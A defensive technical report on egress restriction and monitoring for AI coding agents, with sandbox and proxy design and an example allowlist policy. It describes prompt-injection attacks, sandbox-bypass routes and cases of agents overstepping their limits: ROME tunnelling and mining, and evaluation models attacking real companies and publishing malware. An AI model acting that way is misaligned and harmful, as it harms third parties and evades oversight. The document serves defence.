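# Restricting outbound connections and detecting abnormal tool use and build activity in AI agent deployments

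## Agents, build pipelines and the harm an outbound connection can do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps. Companies use agents to write and test code, sort bug reports and run cloud infrastructure, and nearly all of that work needs a network. The same network access lets an agent send private data to a stranger or attack a machine unrelated to its task. Operators' two main defences are to restrict egress, the traffic that leaves a system for a destination outside it, and to monitor the agent and the software pipelines it triggers for abnormal activity. Firewalls and intrusion detection protected ordinary servers in these ways long before language models existed. But an agent's behaviour isn't specified in advance, because the model chooses each step as it goes, partly based on text that outsiders wrote.

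### A coding agent at work

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes the core of an agent as a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it, updates the state, and repeats until it reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses to continue. Each request to run a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments ("run this shell command", "read this file"). Some tools come with the agent, and others are provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to discover and call external tools and data sources.

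By default, a coding agent runs commands with the same permissions as the person who started it, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes. That person's machine often holds access tokens, login keys and unpublished source code. Many operators therefore run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach.

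The agent's work usually ends in a build chain, which fetches dependencies (other people's packages that the software relies on), then compiles, tests, packages and publishes the software. A build runner is the machine or container that executes those steps. On GitHub, the largest public code host, an event such as a new pull request (a proposed code change) can start a runner automatically. According to Microsoft (2026), that runner may receive the repository's contents, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys to third-party services.

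Suppose a company keeps its application in a private repository but takes bug reports through a public issue tracker. A developer tells an agent to fix a date bug reported in one of the issues. The agent reads the issue, edits the private code, installs a package for handling dates and starts a build.

| Step | Network connection | What goes out | What comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next action (every step) | Agent to model provider | Everything in the model's context, private code included | The next tool call |
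| Read the issue | Agent to code host, often through an MCP server | An access token and the issue number | Text that anyone may have written |
| Copy the private repository | Agent to code host | An access token | Private source code |
| Edit the code | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Install the date package | Agent to a public registry, or to an internal package proxy that fetches and stores packages | A package name and version | Code, some of which may run at once |
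| Run the tests locally | None by design, but the new code can open its own | Whatever that code sends | Whatever that code requests |
| Open a pull request | Agent to code host | The edited code and a description | A confirmation |
| Build | Runner to registries, test services and publishing sites | Credentials, test traffic, the finished package | Dependencies and build tools |
| Reply on the issue | Agent to code host | A comment that the public can read | A confirmation |

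Every step except the editing makes outbound connections. Most of these connections begin with a lookup that turns a site's name into a network address, and the lookup also sends a message to another server.

Two entries are easy to overlook, the connection to the model provider and the build. The connection to the provider carries private code outside the company at every step, unless the company runs the model itself. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) treats that connection as internal to the agent and assumes that the provider does not collude with an attacker. The build runner has its own credentials and its own route to the internet, so a company can lock down the agent's sandbox and still leave the runner unrestricted.

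### Three causes of harmful activity

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or repository, to steer its actions. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In the running example, the most obvious place for an attacker to plant instructions is the issue. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a nearly identical case. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues of a public repository, and one issue contained an attacker's instructions. Although every tool worked as intended, the agent fetched data from the user's private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, and put it into a public pull request.

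A year later, the security firm Noma found a similar weakness, called GitLost, in GitHub's own agent service, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The vulnerable set-up let the agent read an issue, read the organisation's other repositories (including private ones) and post comments. The attack as described fails if the agent lacks any one of these abilities.

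Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display to people but an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model complied once they stripped out the hidden comments.

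Those figures are only partly reassuring. The search covered only hidden text, so an attack in plain sight would not count. A rate per item is also a poor measure of the risk to a particular agent, because attackers choose their targets. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted maintainers' own triage, review or build agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's configuration first.

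A malicious dependency or tool can do harm without persuading the model to do anything. If the date package contains hostile code, that code can run during installation with whatever access the agent has, even if the model's only mistake was picking the package. The tools around the agent carry the same risk. According to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered malicious versions of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. The malicious code gathered information about developers' machines and tried to install a backdoor.

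The two causes can also combine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file of instructions, disguised as engineering guidelines, that told OpenAI's Codex agent to install a malicious package. The security firm Forever found the file on a customer's computer and reports that Codex ran the planted code in more than 90% of its attempts, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the malware. (The figure comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.)

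The remaining cause is an agent exceeding its scope while pursuing its assigned task, with no attacker involved. An agent's scope is the set of targets, actions and network boundaries authorised for that task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK cyber agencies, gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and so disables security updates to avoid reboots.

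The best documented case of unprompted network activity by an agent in training is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on a model named ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts that the team's training servers were probing internal network resources and producing traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The agent had also opened a tunnel to an outside address. No prompt had asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. That explanation is plausible but less convincing for the mining, which has no obvious use in a coding task. There is stronger evidence that the agent caused the traffic, because the alerts coincided with particular training episodes whose logs contained the tool calls that led to it.

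### Why the requests look alike

In the running example, the upload that opens a pull request could contain fifty customer records for several reasons. The issue may have contained hidden instructions to fetch them. The date package may have found the agent's access token and used it. Or the agent may have been unable to reproduce the bug with invented dates and copied in real records as test data. In each case, the request goes to the same host, with the same credential and protocol, as an ordinary pull request, and differs only in containing the records.

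Hempel and colleagues make the point formally. Their monitor sits outside the agent's environment and records every operation that crosses the boundary as an event

$$e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)$$

where $ch$ is the channel (file, network or control), $dir$ the direction, $op$ the operation, $obj$ the outside source or target, and $v$ the content. No field records the cause. A tool call, a shell command and a script that the agent wrote a minute ago all produce the same kind of event.

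This helps enforcement, because a rule that blocks unknown destinations works whether the connection results from a stranger's instruction, a bad package or an agent that exceeds its task. A monitor that inspects only declared tool calls can miss the connection because, as NVIDIA notes, the agent application can no longer see what a command does after handing control to another process.

This makes diagnosis harder, especially when the early steps are harmless in themselves. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows a set-up guide and installs a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a change to the repository. Legitimate projects do this routinely. The guide turns out to be hostile only when the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The ROME team had similar trouble. They first took the firewall alerts for a misconfigured egress control or a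 break-in from outside, and found the real source only after matching the firewall's timestamps against records of the agent's actions.

### Four harms that need a connection

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. In the running example, it could expose the private source code and any credentials the agent or the runner can read. The company can replace a stolen credential, but it cannot make leaked code private again.

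An outbound connection can also give an attacker remote control. The compromised machine contacts the attacker's server and then takes commands over the same connection. Since the connection starts from inside, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it. The tunnel in *Let It Flow* was of this type, although the paper identifies no attacker at the other end. NVIDIA's security team ranks remote access as the most obvious and direct threat from network access, ahead of data theft.

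When an agent downloads hostile code, the outgoing request may contain only the name of a package, so a filter that looks for secrets in outbound traffic would find none. The damage comes after the download, and some of it, such as deleted files or altered source code, needs no further connection.

An agent with outbound access can harm third parties while the operator's own data stays where it was. It can attack someone else's system or publish something that harms the people who install it. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two such cases from the laboratories' own evaluations in 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic agent published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. An operator who monitors only for leaks of its own secrets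 would miss this harm.

These harms often follow one another. For example, a hostile package opens a remote connection, and the attacker uses it to take data. Blocking an early step then prevents the later ones. But plenty of harm occurs over connections that the operator means to allow. In one attempt that Microsoft observed, an outsider disguised an attack as a feature request. The project's bot, which connected only to its usual code host, inserted malicious code into a documentation page and opened a pull request. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code would have run in the browsers of the site's visitors.

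### The confinement problem

Computer scientists knew of the underlying problem long before language models existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else owns. The service needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it does not pass the data on to its owner. Access control cannot prevent this, because the customer has deliberately granted the access. Unlike poor work, which shows up as wrong results, a leak generally leaves no sign.

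Lampson sorted the routes by which data might escape from a service into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. With storage, the service writes a file that the service's owner can read later. His example of a legitimate channel was the bill, since the owner must get a copy and a dishonest service could encode customer data in the amount. Covert channels are effects never meant to carry information, such as the load that a program places on a shared machine.

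Lampson proposed confining, in turn, every untrusted program that the confined program calls. Forbidding it to call any other program would solve the problem, but he judged that rule quite impractical. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed that the customer determine what goes into them. This is simple for the bill, which the customer calculates and the service can accept or reject. For covert channels, the operating system has to enforce the customer's choice, for instance by slowing the program down. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

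Lampson's case closely resembles that of a coding agent, which has to read the private repository to fix the bug. The agent's public reply on the issue corresponds to the bill, because the agent writes it and outsiders are supposed to receive it. Confining every program the agent calls would mean confining the date package, the MCP server and the build runner. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. An agent breaks that condition if it saves notes from a private repository and works on a public one the next day.

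His remedy for the bill works less well for agents. A developer could restrict the agent's reply to a fixed form, such as "fixed in version 2.3", which would be enough for some jobs. But to restrict a pull request in the same way, the developer would have to write the code themselves.

Agents are harder to confine than the services Lampson considered in one respect. He worried about leaks to the service's owner, whereas an agent may leak data to anyone who can get text into its input. Even a small leak can do serious harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a capable agent can use a nearly closed channel to send the single most damaging fact, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, which takes one bit. The argument is theoretical and the paper reports no experiment to support it, but it is a good reason not to assume that a low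 data rate is safe.

### Prevention, detection and response

Prevention limits which connections the system can make. It usually starts with default deny, a policy that blocks every connection not explicitly permitted, and an allowlist of the permitted destinations or actions. An operator can apply the policy at an egress proxy, a server outside the agent's environment through which all the agent's outbound traffic must pass.

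Hempel and colleagues divide the job into confinement and authorisation. Confinement ensures that nothing leaves except through the monitor. It can hold even against a thoroughly hostile agent, provided that the isolation has no gaps and the monitor works correctly. Authorisation is the choice of what to let through. It has no such guarantee because it depends on what the user wanted, which users rarely state fully.

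Detection checks whether activity departs from what the agent or pipeline normally does, or from what its task calls for. An operator needs a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour to compare new activity against, and must accept some false alarms. Detection matters most on permitted connections, because prevention does not block them, but it is also hardest there. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent that misuses its own valid identity produces logs that look legitimate. Lampson's silent leak makes detection harder still, which is a reason to put prevention first for data whose disclosure would be serious. How much prevention and detection an operator needs also depends on the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person approving or checking each action.

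Once an operator has reason to believe that something has gone wrong, they have to work out what to stop and what has already got out. The response also depends on the cause. After an injection, the operator has to find the planted text before another agent reads it. A bad package may be on every machine that installed it, including the build runners. If the agent exceeded its scope unprompted, removing a file or package does not fix the problem, and the operator has to change the agent's permissions or the agent itself. The firewall alerts showed the ROME team when the traffic occurred and what type it was, but the team needed records of the agent's activity to find the cause.

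## How outbound connections are restricted

An egress restriction limits which outside destinations a system may connect to, and the operator applies it to the connection itself. Instructions to the model, limits on the agent's tools and filters on what the agent sends are separate measures. They can help, but data can still reach an unknown server if one of them fails.

An instruction such as "contact only GitHub" works only if the model follows it. Such instructions change behaviour. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an experiment in which removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. But text planted by an attacker can contradict the operator's instruction, and the instruction has no effect on the code in a hostile package.

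An operator can also take away the agent's browser or forbid certain commands. This does little if the agent still has a shell, because a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. ShellSieve, a study covered in Rashidi's survey, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of workaround. The lists covered all kinds of commands, but a list of forbidden network commands has the same weakness.

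A content filter scans for text that resembles a password or a customer record and blocks it regardless of destination. It can catch a leak to a permitted site, which an egress restriction cannot, but it detects only what its designers anticipated. Pipelock, an open-source proxy for agents, combines both methods. The agent's process holds secrets but can reach the internet only through the proxy, which holds none of those secrets and scans requests for anything that resembles one.

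### Why the rule belongs outside the agent's process

The simplest place to put a network rule is in the agent application, which can check each tool call before running it. However, if the application forbids the download program `curl` but allows the agent to run the project's tests, a test file can still open a connection, because the tests run in a separate process that the application doesn't monitor. NVIDIA reports that attackers commonly use this kind of indirection, reaching a restricted tool through an approved one. An agent can also do this without an attacker, by writing a script.

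A check inside the application can also fail because of bugs in the application. According to Rashidi, versions of Claude Code before 2.0.65 had a flaw that let a malicious repository extract data, including API keys, before the user had confirmed that they trusted the repository.

When the operating system enforces a restriction on outbound connections, the restriction applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started. For this reason, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, lists network controls at that level as mandatory.

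Network restrictions enforced outside the agent can still fail if the agent can edit the files they depend on. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, written for NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, warns that an agent with write access to system directories could replace programs or change which certificates the system trusts and how it looks up names. File and network isolation depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out login keys, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

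OpenShell fixes its file rules when it creates a sandbox and allows network rules to change while the sandbox runs. By default, if the kernel cannot apply the file rules, the sandbox starts without them and logs a severe warning. An operator who relies on those rules has to choose the setting that prevents the sandbox from starting in that case.

### Following one request out of the sandbox

In the running example, the agent has to read issue 42 in the public tracker. It runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which requests the issue from `api.github.com` over an encrypted connection.

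The request first reaches the edge of the sandbox's own network. A network namespace is a Linux kernel feature that gives a group of processes their own network interfaces and routes. OpenShell's namespace has a single link, which leads to an address on the host machine where the egress proxy listens. Programs usually find a proxy through an environment variable, which they can ignore. Inside the namespace, a program that ignores the variable cannot connect anywhere else. A firewall can do the same by dropping every packet not addressed to the proxy.

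Firewall rules at this level can use network addresses, ports and protocols, but not site names. Large hosting providers serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses and change those addresses often, so a list of allowed addresses tends to be too broad and out of date. A firewall could allow GitHub's addresses directly, without a proxy, but it is better suited to forcing all traffic through the proxy.

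An agent might be able to tamper with a proxy inside its own sandbox, so the proxy's location matters. NVIDIA's security guide places the proxy on the host's side of the link, but a short promotional page from the company, *Which AI agent runtime blocks all outbound network connections by default* (2026), places it inside the sandbox. The guide is much more detailed and probably more reliable, but an operator should check where the proxy runs.

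Next, a server called a DNS resolver turns `api.github.com` into an address. The resolver can refuse to answer for names that are not on the allowlist. It does not receive what the program sends afterwards, and a program that already has an address can skip the lookup. Because lookups can carry information out, NVIDIA recommends limiting sandboxes to designated resolvers. A program that uses a proxy can also send the name to the proxy, which then does the lookup, in which case the sandbox needs no DNS access.

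The address a permitted name resolves to also needs checking, because whoever owns the name can point it at an internal address. One such address, 169.254.169.254, gives programs on many cloud machines access to credentials. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the name resolves to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the program connects. OpenShell resolves the name after the policy has approved it. It always rejects addresses that refer to the machine itself or its immediate network link, and it rejects other private addresses unless the operator has declared the exact hostname. Codex makes a similar check, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes as "best-effort". Full protection would require the connection to use the address that passed the check.

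The connection then begins with a message that normally reveals the site's name. Web traffic uses an encryption protocol called TLS, and a server may hold certificates for many sites, so the client names the one it wants in an unencrypted field called Server Name Indication. A filter can read `api.github.com` there and allow or drop the connection without decrypting anything. The path, operation and content remain encrypted, so the filter cannot distinguish reading an issue from creating a repository. The client also fills in this field itself, so it can name one site there and request another at the same hosting provider in the encrypted traffic that follows, without the filter detecting the mismatch.

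Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name from the filter. The site publishes a public key, usually in DNS, and the client uses it to encrypt the part of its first message that contains the real name. The readable part typically names only the hosting provider, so the filter can no longer tell the provider's customers apart. An operator could allow or block the whole provider, or set the resolver to withhold ECH keys so that ordinary programs go back to sending the name openly, but hostile code could bring its own key. Blocking every connection that appears to use ECH would also block some browser connections that don't use it, because some browsers send a dummy ECH field anyway.

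ECH matters less if the client has to request connections through an egress proxy, because each request includes the destination. The proxy still has to decrypt the traffic to inspect its contents.

To let a proxy decrypt the sandbox's traffic, the operator makes the sandbox's programs trust an additional certificate authority. When `gh` connects, the proxy presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`, decrypts the request, checks it and opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub. OpenShell does this automatically and creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. The proxy can read the request's method, path, headers and body, so it can let the agent read an issue but not write one. It can also change the request before forwarding it.

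Some programs reject the proxy's certificate because they carry their own list of trusted authorities, and some services require a certificate from the client. OpenShell can skip decryption for a specific destination, but it then relays that traffic without inspecting it. Decryption also does not reveal material that the agent encrypted or disguised before sending. Because the proxy handles decrypted traffic, anyone who breaks into it gains more than they would from any single sandbox.

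### Rules by program, method and path

A sandbox contains a lot of code besides the agent, so a rule that names only a host lets all of it connect. Every network rule in OpenShell therefore lists the programs that may use it. The proxy reads the kernel's record of which program opened the connection and looks up the chain of processes that started it. It also takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each program at first use, and refuses the connection if somebody replaces the program later in the session. (A program that somebody replaced before its first use would pass.)

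If the rule for GitHub allows only `gh`, code in the date package cannot connect to GitHub directly, but it can run `gh`, which is allowed to connect. Per-program rules limit the ways hostile code can connect out, and they work best when the approved programs can do little harm.

Git uses POST requests both to fetch and to push code over HTTPS, although GET is normally the method for reading data and POST the method for submitting it. A rule that checks only the HTTP method therefore can't allow fetches while blocking pushes, but a rule that also checks the path can. Fetch requests go to a path ending in `git-upload-pack` and push requests to one ending in `git-receive-pack` (the names describe the transfer from the server's side). The policy in NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* allows only the fetch path, so an agent can download repositories but cannot send changes back.

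A request's path does not always show what the request will do either. GitHub's GraphQL interface receives every operation at the same path, and the request body specifies whether to read an issue or delete a repository. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that OpenShell can parse these bodies and apply rules to the operations inside. Some clients send only a short code that stands for a saved query, and OpenShell denies these requests unless the operator has registered what the code means.

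OpenShell's defaults could surprise an operator because they allow requests that violate a policy's method and path rules. The proxy checks only the host, port and program unless a rule specifies a protocol such as REST (the usual style of web interface, in which the method and path identify the operation). Even then, method and path rules start in "audit" mode, in which OpenShell logs violations but still forwards the requests.

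### Keeping credentials away from the agent

The agent needs a token to use the private repository, and any code that can read the agent's environment can steal a token stored there. With credential injection, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real token as the request leaves. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running the OpenClaw agent inside OpenShell, works this way, and the proxy rewrites the authorisation header or part of the web address. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar proxy for Git, which checks that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch before attaching the GitHub token.

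A thief who takes the placeholder cannot use it anywhere else. But someone who controls the agent can still make any request the policy allows, with the real token attached, so the token should have narrow permissions. The proxy also has to send each token only to its intended destination. Otherwise, a request to another permitted site could expose the real token to that site.

OpenShell treats the key for the model provider the same way. The agent sends its requests to a local name, `inference.local`, and the gateway adds the key outside the sandbox. A program cannot reuse this connection to reach another site. NVIDIA advises against adding the provider's address to the allowlist, because the agent could then use a stolen key to reach the provider without going through `inference.local`.

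The proxy can inject credentials only into connections that it decrypts. Pipelock leaves secrets with the agent, which avoids the work of moving every credential to the proxy. However, its protection on permitted connections then depends on a filter recognising a secret as it leaves, which is a weaker guarantee than never giving the agent the secret.

### A default-deny policy for the date bug

Suppose the company in the running example is called Acme. Its private code is in `acme/app`, its public issue tracker is `acme/tracker`, and an internal package proxy supplies its dependencies. The following policy uses the format in *Customize Sandbox Policies*.

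```yaml
network_policies:
  code_host_api:
    name: code-host-api
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/repos/acme/tracker/issues/*"
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: "/repos/acme/app/pulls"
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/gh }

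  code_host_git:
    name: code-host-git
    endpoints:
      - host: github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/acme/app.git/info/refs*"
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: "/acme/app.git/git-upload-pack"
          - allow:
              method: POST
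              path: "/acme/app.git/git-receive-pack"
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/git }

  packages:
    name: packages
    endpoints:
      - host: packages.acme.internal
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/pip }
```

OpenShell denies anything the policy does not list. The agent can read an issue, fetch and push code, open a pull request and install packages. The connection to the model needs no policy entry because it goes through `inference.local`. OpenShell accepts the package proxy's private address because the policy gives the proxy's exact name.

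The policy deliberately does not allow the agent to reply on the public issue, so the developer has to post the reply. This takes a minute of the developer's time and removes the most direct way for a prompt-injected agent to publish private code. The GitLost attack on GitHub's agent service, for example, worked only because the agent could post a comment.

When `gh` requests issue 42, it can connect only to the proxy. The proxy finds the host, port and program together in one entry and checks that the host name does not resolve to an address that OpenShell always rejects. It then decrypts the request, matches the method and path to the first rule, inserts the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

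Suppose the date package contains hostile code, which runs under Python during the tests and tries to contact an unfamiliar server. A direct connection fails because the namespace has no route for it. If the code uses the proxy, the proxy finds no entry for that server, refuses the connection, and logs the host, port and program. The proxy would also refuse a connection to `api.github.com`, because the entry for that host does not list Python.

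In another attempt, hidden text in the issue leads the agent to try to post some of the private code as a public comment. The agent runs `gh`, which sends a POST to `/repos/acme/tracker/issues/42/comments`. The host, port and program are all allowed, so a policy that checked only those would let the request through. This proxy decrypts the request, finds no rule for that method and path, and returns an error. In audit mode, it would have logged the violation but let the request through, making the code public.

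The policy has limits that method and path rules cannot fix. It does not restrict which branch the agent pushes to, because Git puts the branch name in the request body. It would also allow a pull request that contained customer records.

### Building the allowlist from observed traffic

Acme would probably not get this policy right the first time. For instance, `*` in an OpenShell path matches only one segment, so the rule for reading issues does not cover comments on those issues, where the developer may have described the bug. NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal policy and using the log of denied requests to find what is missing. For method and path rules, it suggests running in audit mode until the log shows that the rules fit the work before enforcing them.

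New rules take effect while the sandbox is running. But OpenShell does not interrupt raw data streams that are already open, so withdrawing a permission may not stop a transfer in progress.

The log records what programs tried to do, which may differ from what the task requires. The default policy in the *Default Policy Reference* lets Claude Code reach Statsig, which controls optional features, and Sentry, which collects error reports, and the proxy does not decrypt either connection. An operator who approves everything in the log would probably add such services without asking whether the job needs them. If a hostile package was already present, its destination would be in the log too. A list based on a week of traffic will also omit destinations used only by a task that runs once a quarter.

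Someone therefore has to judge each entry, and research offers little help. Rashidi found that the access-control and enforcement papers in the survey all assume the policy is correct. None studies what happens when someone in a hurry grants too much access.

Allowlists suit agents with predictable tasks, but an agent that researches open questions has to visit sites that nobody could have listed in advance. Codex accepts a single `*` rule that permits every public host the user has not denied, so the operator has to list forbidden hosts instead of permitted ones. OpenAI says to treat this rule as broad network access.

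A deployment can also let the agent read the web without giving its commands network access. By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The index may be out of date or lack the page the agent needs, and its text can still contain planted instructions.

ceLLMate, a system in Rashidi's survey, restricts browser agents by filtering their HTTP requests. The reasoning is that any change the agent makes on a site must eventually reach the site's server as a request. An operator could use this approach to let an agent read widely while preventing purchases or posts. It gives less protection against leaks, because even a request to read a page can carry data in its address.

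### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

Many developers will never write a policy, so the product's defaults determine what their agent can reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen nearly opposite defaults, according to their documentation.

| | Codex on a developer's machine | Codex cloud | Claude Code on a developer's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access for commands at the start | Off | On during setup, off once the agent starts | The user's own access, because the sandbox is off |
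| Effect of the main network setting | Opens unrestricted access unless the user also enables the network proxy | Opens full access or access to an allowlist of domains | Turns on the sandbox, which by default asks for approval at each new domain |
| What the restriction leaves out | The web search tool, which has its own setting | Setup scripts, which have full internet access | Web tools, MCP servers and hooks |

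By default, the Codex agent is offline, while approved commands in Claude Code can reach whatever the developer can reach. Claude Code asks for permission before running many commands, but this check doesn't restrict the connections a command makes once it is approved.

Codex has separate settings for network access and for the proxy that limits it. OpenAI states that turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted outbound access. The proxy permits no outside destination until the user adds one. In the cloud version, Codex makes stored secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from an agent hijacked by prompt injection, but hostile code in a package would run during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises users who give the agent itself network access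 to permit only the domains and HTTP methods the agent needs.

Claude Code's sandbox, once on, covers shell commands and every process they start. As of October 2026, Anthropic lists several ways for a command to run outside it:

- On native Windows, commands run without a sandbox. On other systems the same happens if a required component is missing, unless the user has told Claude Code to exit instead.
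- When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve this, but an existing rule that allows `curl` commands, for example, also approves the retry, with no prompt.
- Users can turn the retry off. Before version 2.1.285, however, a settings file in the project could turn it back on, so a downloaded repository could loosen the user's own restriction.

According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox's network filter checks domains but does not otherwise inspect traffic. Such a filter would allow both `gh` requests to `api.github.com` in Acme's example. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime, so that MCP servers and hooks are behind the same boundary as shell commands.

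### The research evidence

Nearly everything above comes from designs and vendors' documentation, and direct tests are scarce. In a July 2026 survey, Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the execution security of coding agents into 17 categories and placed only one under network egress control. Rashidi cautions that the search was not exhaustive, so a category with one paper may be a new line of research, or the search may have missed other papers.

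*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) is about an assistant that deals with other companies' agents on a user's behalf, for example to book a trip. The assistant can read the user's calendar, finances and health information. The other agent may try to extract private details or manipulate the assistant into doing something the user did not want.

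The team put a firewall on each side of the assistant. On the side facing the other agent, a language model converts each incoming message into fixed fields, such as a price or a star rating, and an ordinary program then discards anything that does not fit. Names become labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as something like `hotel_3`.

The other firewall sits between the assistant and the user's data and makes the data less specific. An exact age becomes "adult" and a home address becomes a region. This firewall never receives the other agent's messages, so that agent cannot influence it. The team put it there instead of filtering the assistant's replies because the other agent's manipulation could already have shaped those replies.

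They tested the design on 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Averaged over the three domains, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 fell from 84.68% to 10.20% for privacy attacks and from 60.39% to 3.42% for security attacks. For Claude Sonnet 4, the privacy attack rate fell from 72.89% to 16.77%. On the travel tasks, the data firewall alone reduced GPT-5's privacy attack rate from 88.51% to 29.33%, the message firewall alone reduced it to 20.67%, and the two together reduced it to 7.77%. The assistants generally completed their tasks about as well as before.

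These improvements are large, but GPT-5 judged the outcomes, Gomaa also led the work on the benchmark that supplied the attacks, and all four models date from 2025. The bigger limitation for this report is that Abdelnabi and colleagues did not restrict network connections. Neither firewall limits which hosts the assistant may contact or inspects what it sends. The study is good evidence that an agent leaks less through a permitted conversation when it receives less data and when outsiders cannot write to it freely, but it provides no evidence on whether an allowlist or a decrypting proxy works.

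The survey does include evidence about the sandbox these controls depend on. In SandboxEscapeBench, researchers deliberately introduced known weaknesses into containers, and capable models could find and exploit them. A network rule is therefore only as reliable as the isolation that forces traffic through it.

The case for default deny rests mainly on how it works. If the sandbox has no route to a server and the isolation holds, the agent cannot send data there. Showing this doesn't require an experiment, but experiments would help measure how often real allowlists contain gaps and how often developers loosen them to get their work done. The survey reports no measurements of either.

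## What can still pass a restricted boundary

Restricting an agent to approved destinations contains it only if three assumptions hold: the boundary works as the operator believes, the approved destinations cannot pass traffic on or hold stolen data for someone else to collect, and permitted requests carry no secrets. The first assumption failed for Anthropic, which found in July 2026 that its agents had reached the internet because a boundary it relied on was open. The second failed for OpenAI, which found the same month that its agents had got out through an approved service. In both cases the agents had broken into other companies' systems. The third assumption never holds completely.

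### A test environment left online by mistake

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability partly through capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes some exercises that ran in the environment of an outside partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model had internet access even though the prompts stated that it did not. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed old transcripts in late July.

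In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name on the internet and attacked it instead. The model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where the package stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it, including one at a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

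In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems during an exercise. The same partner had built the exercise, which was also online by mistake.

These models found an open connection, so they did not have to break out of their environments. In at least the three cases from July's disclosure, they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is plausible and supports default deny, but default deny only helps operators who have actually put it in place.

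Months of uneventful runs are weak evidence that a sandbox is sealed, because an open one looks the same until an agent tries to leave. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. As an easy basic check, the operator can try to connect to an outside address from every machine in the environment and confirm that each attempt fails.

### Rules for checking the seal

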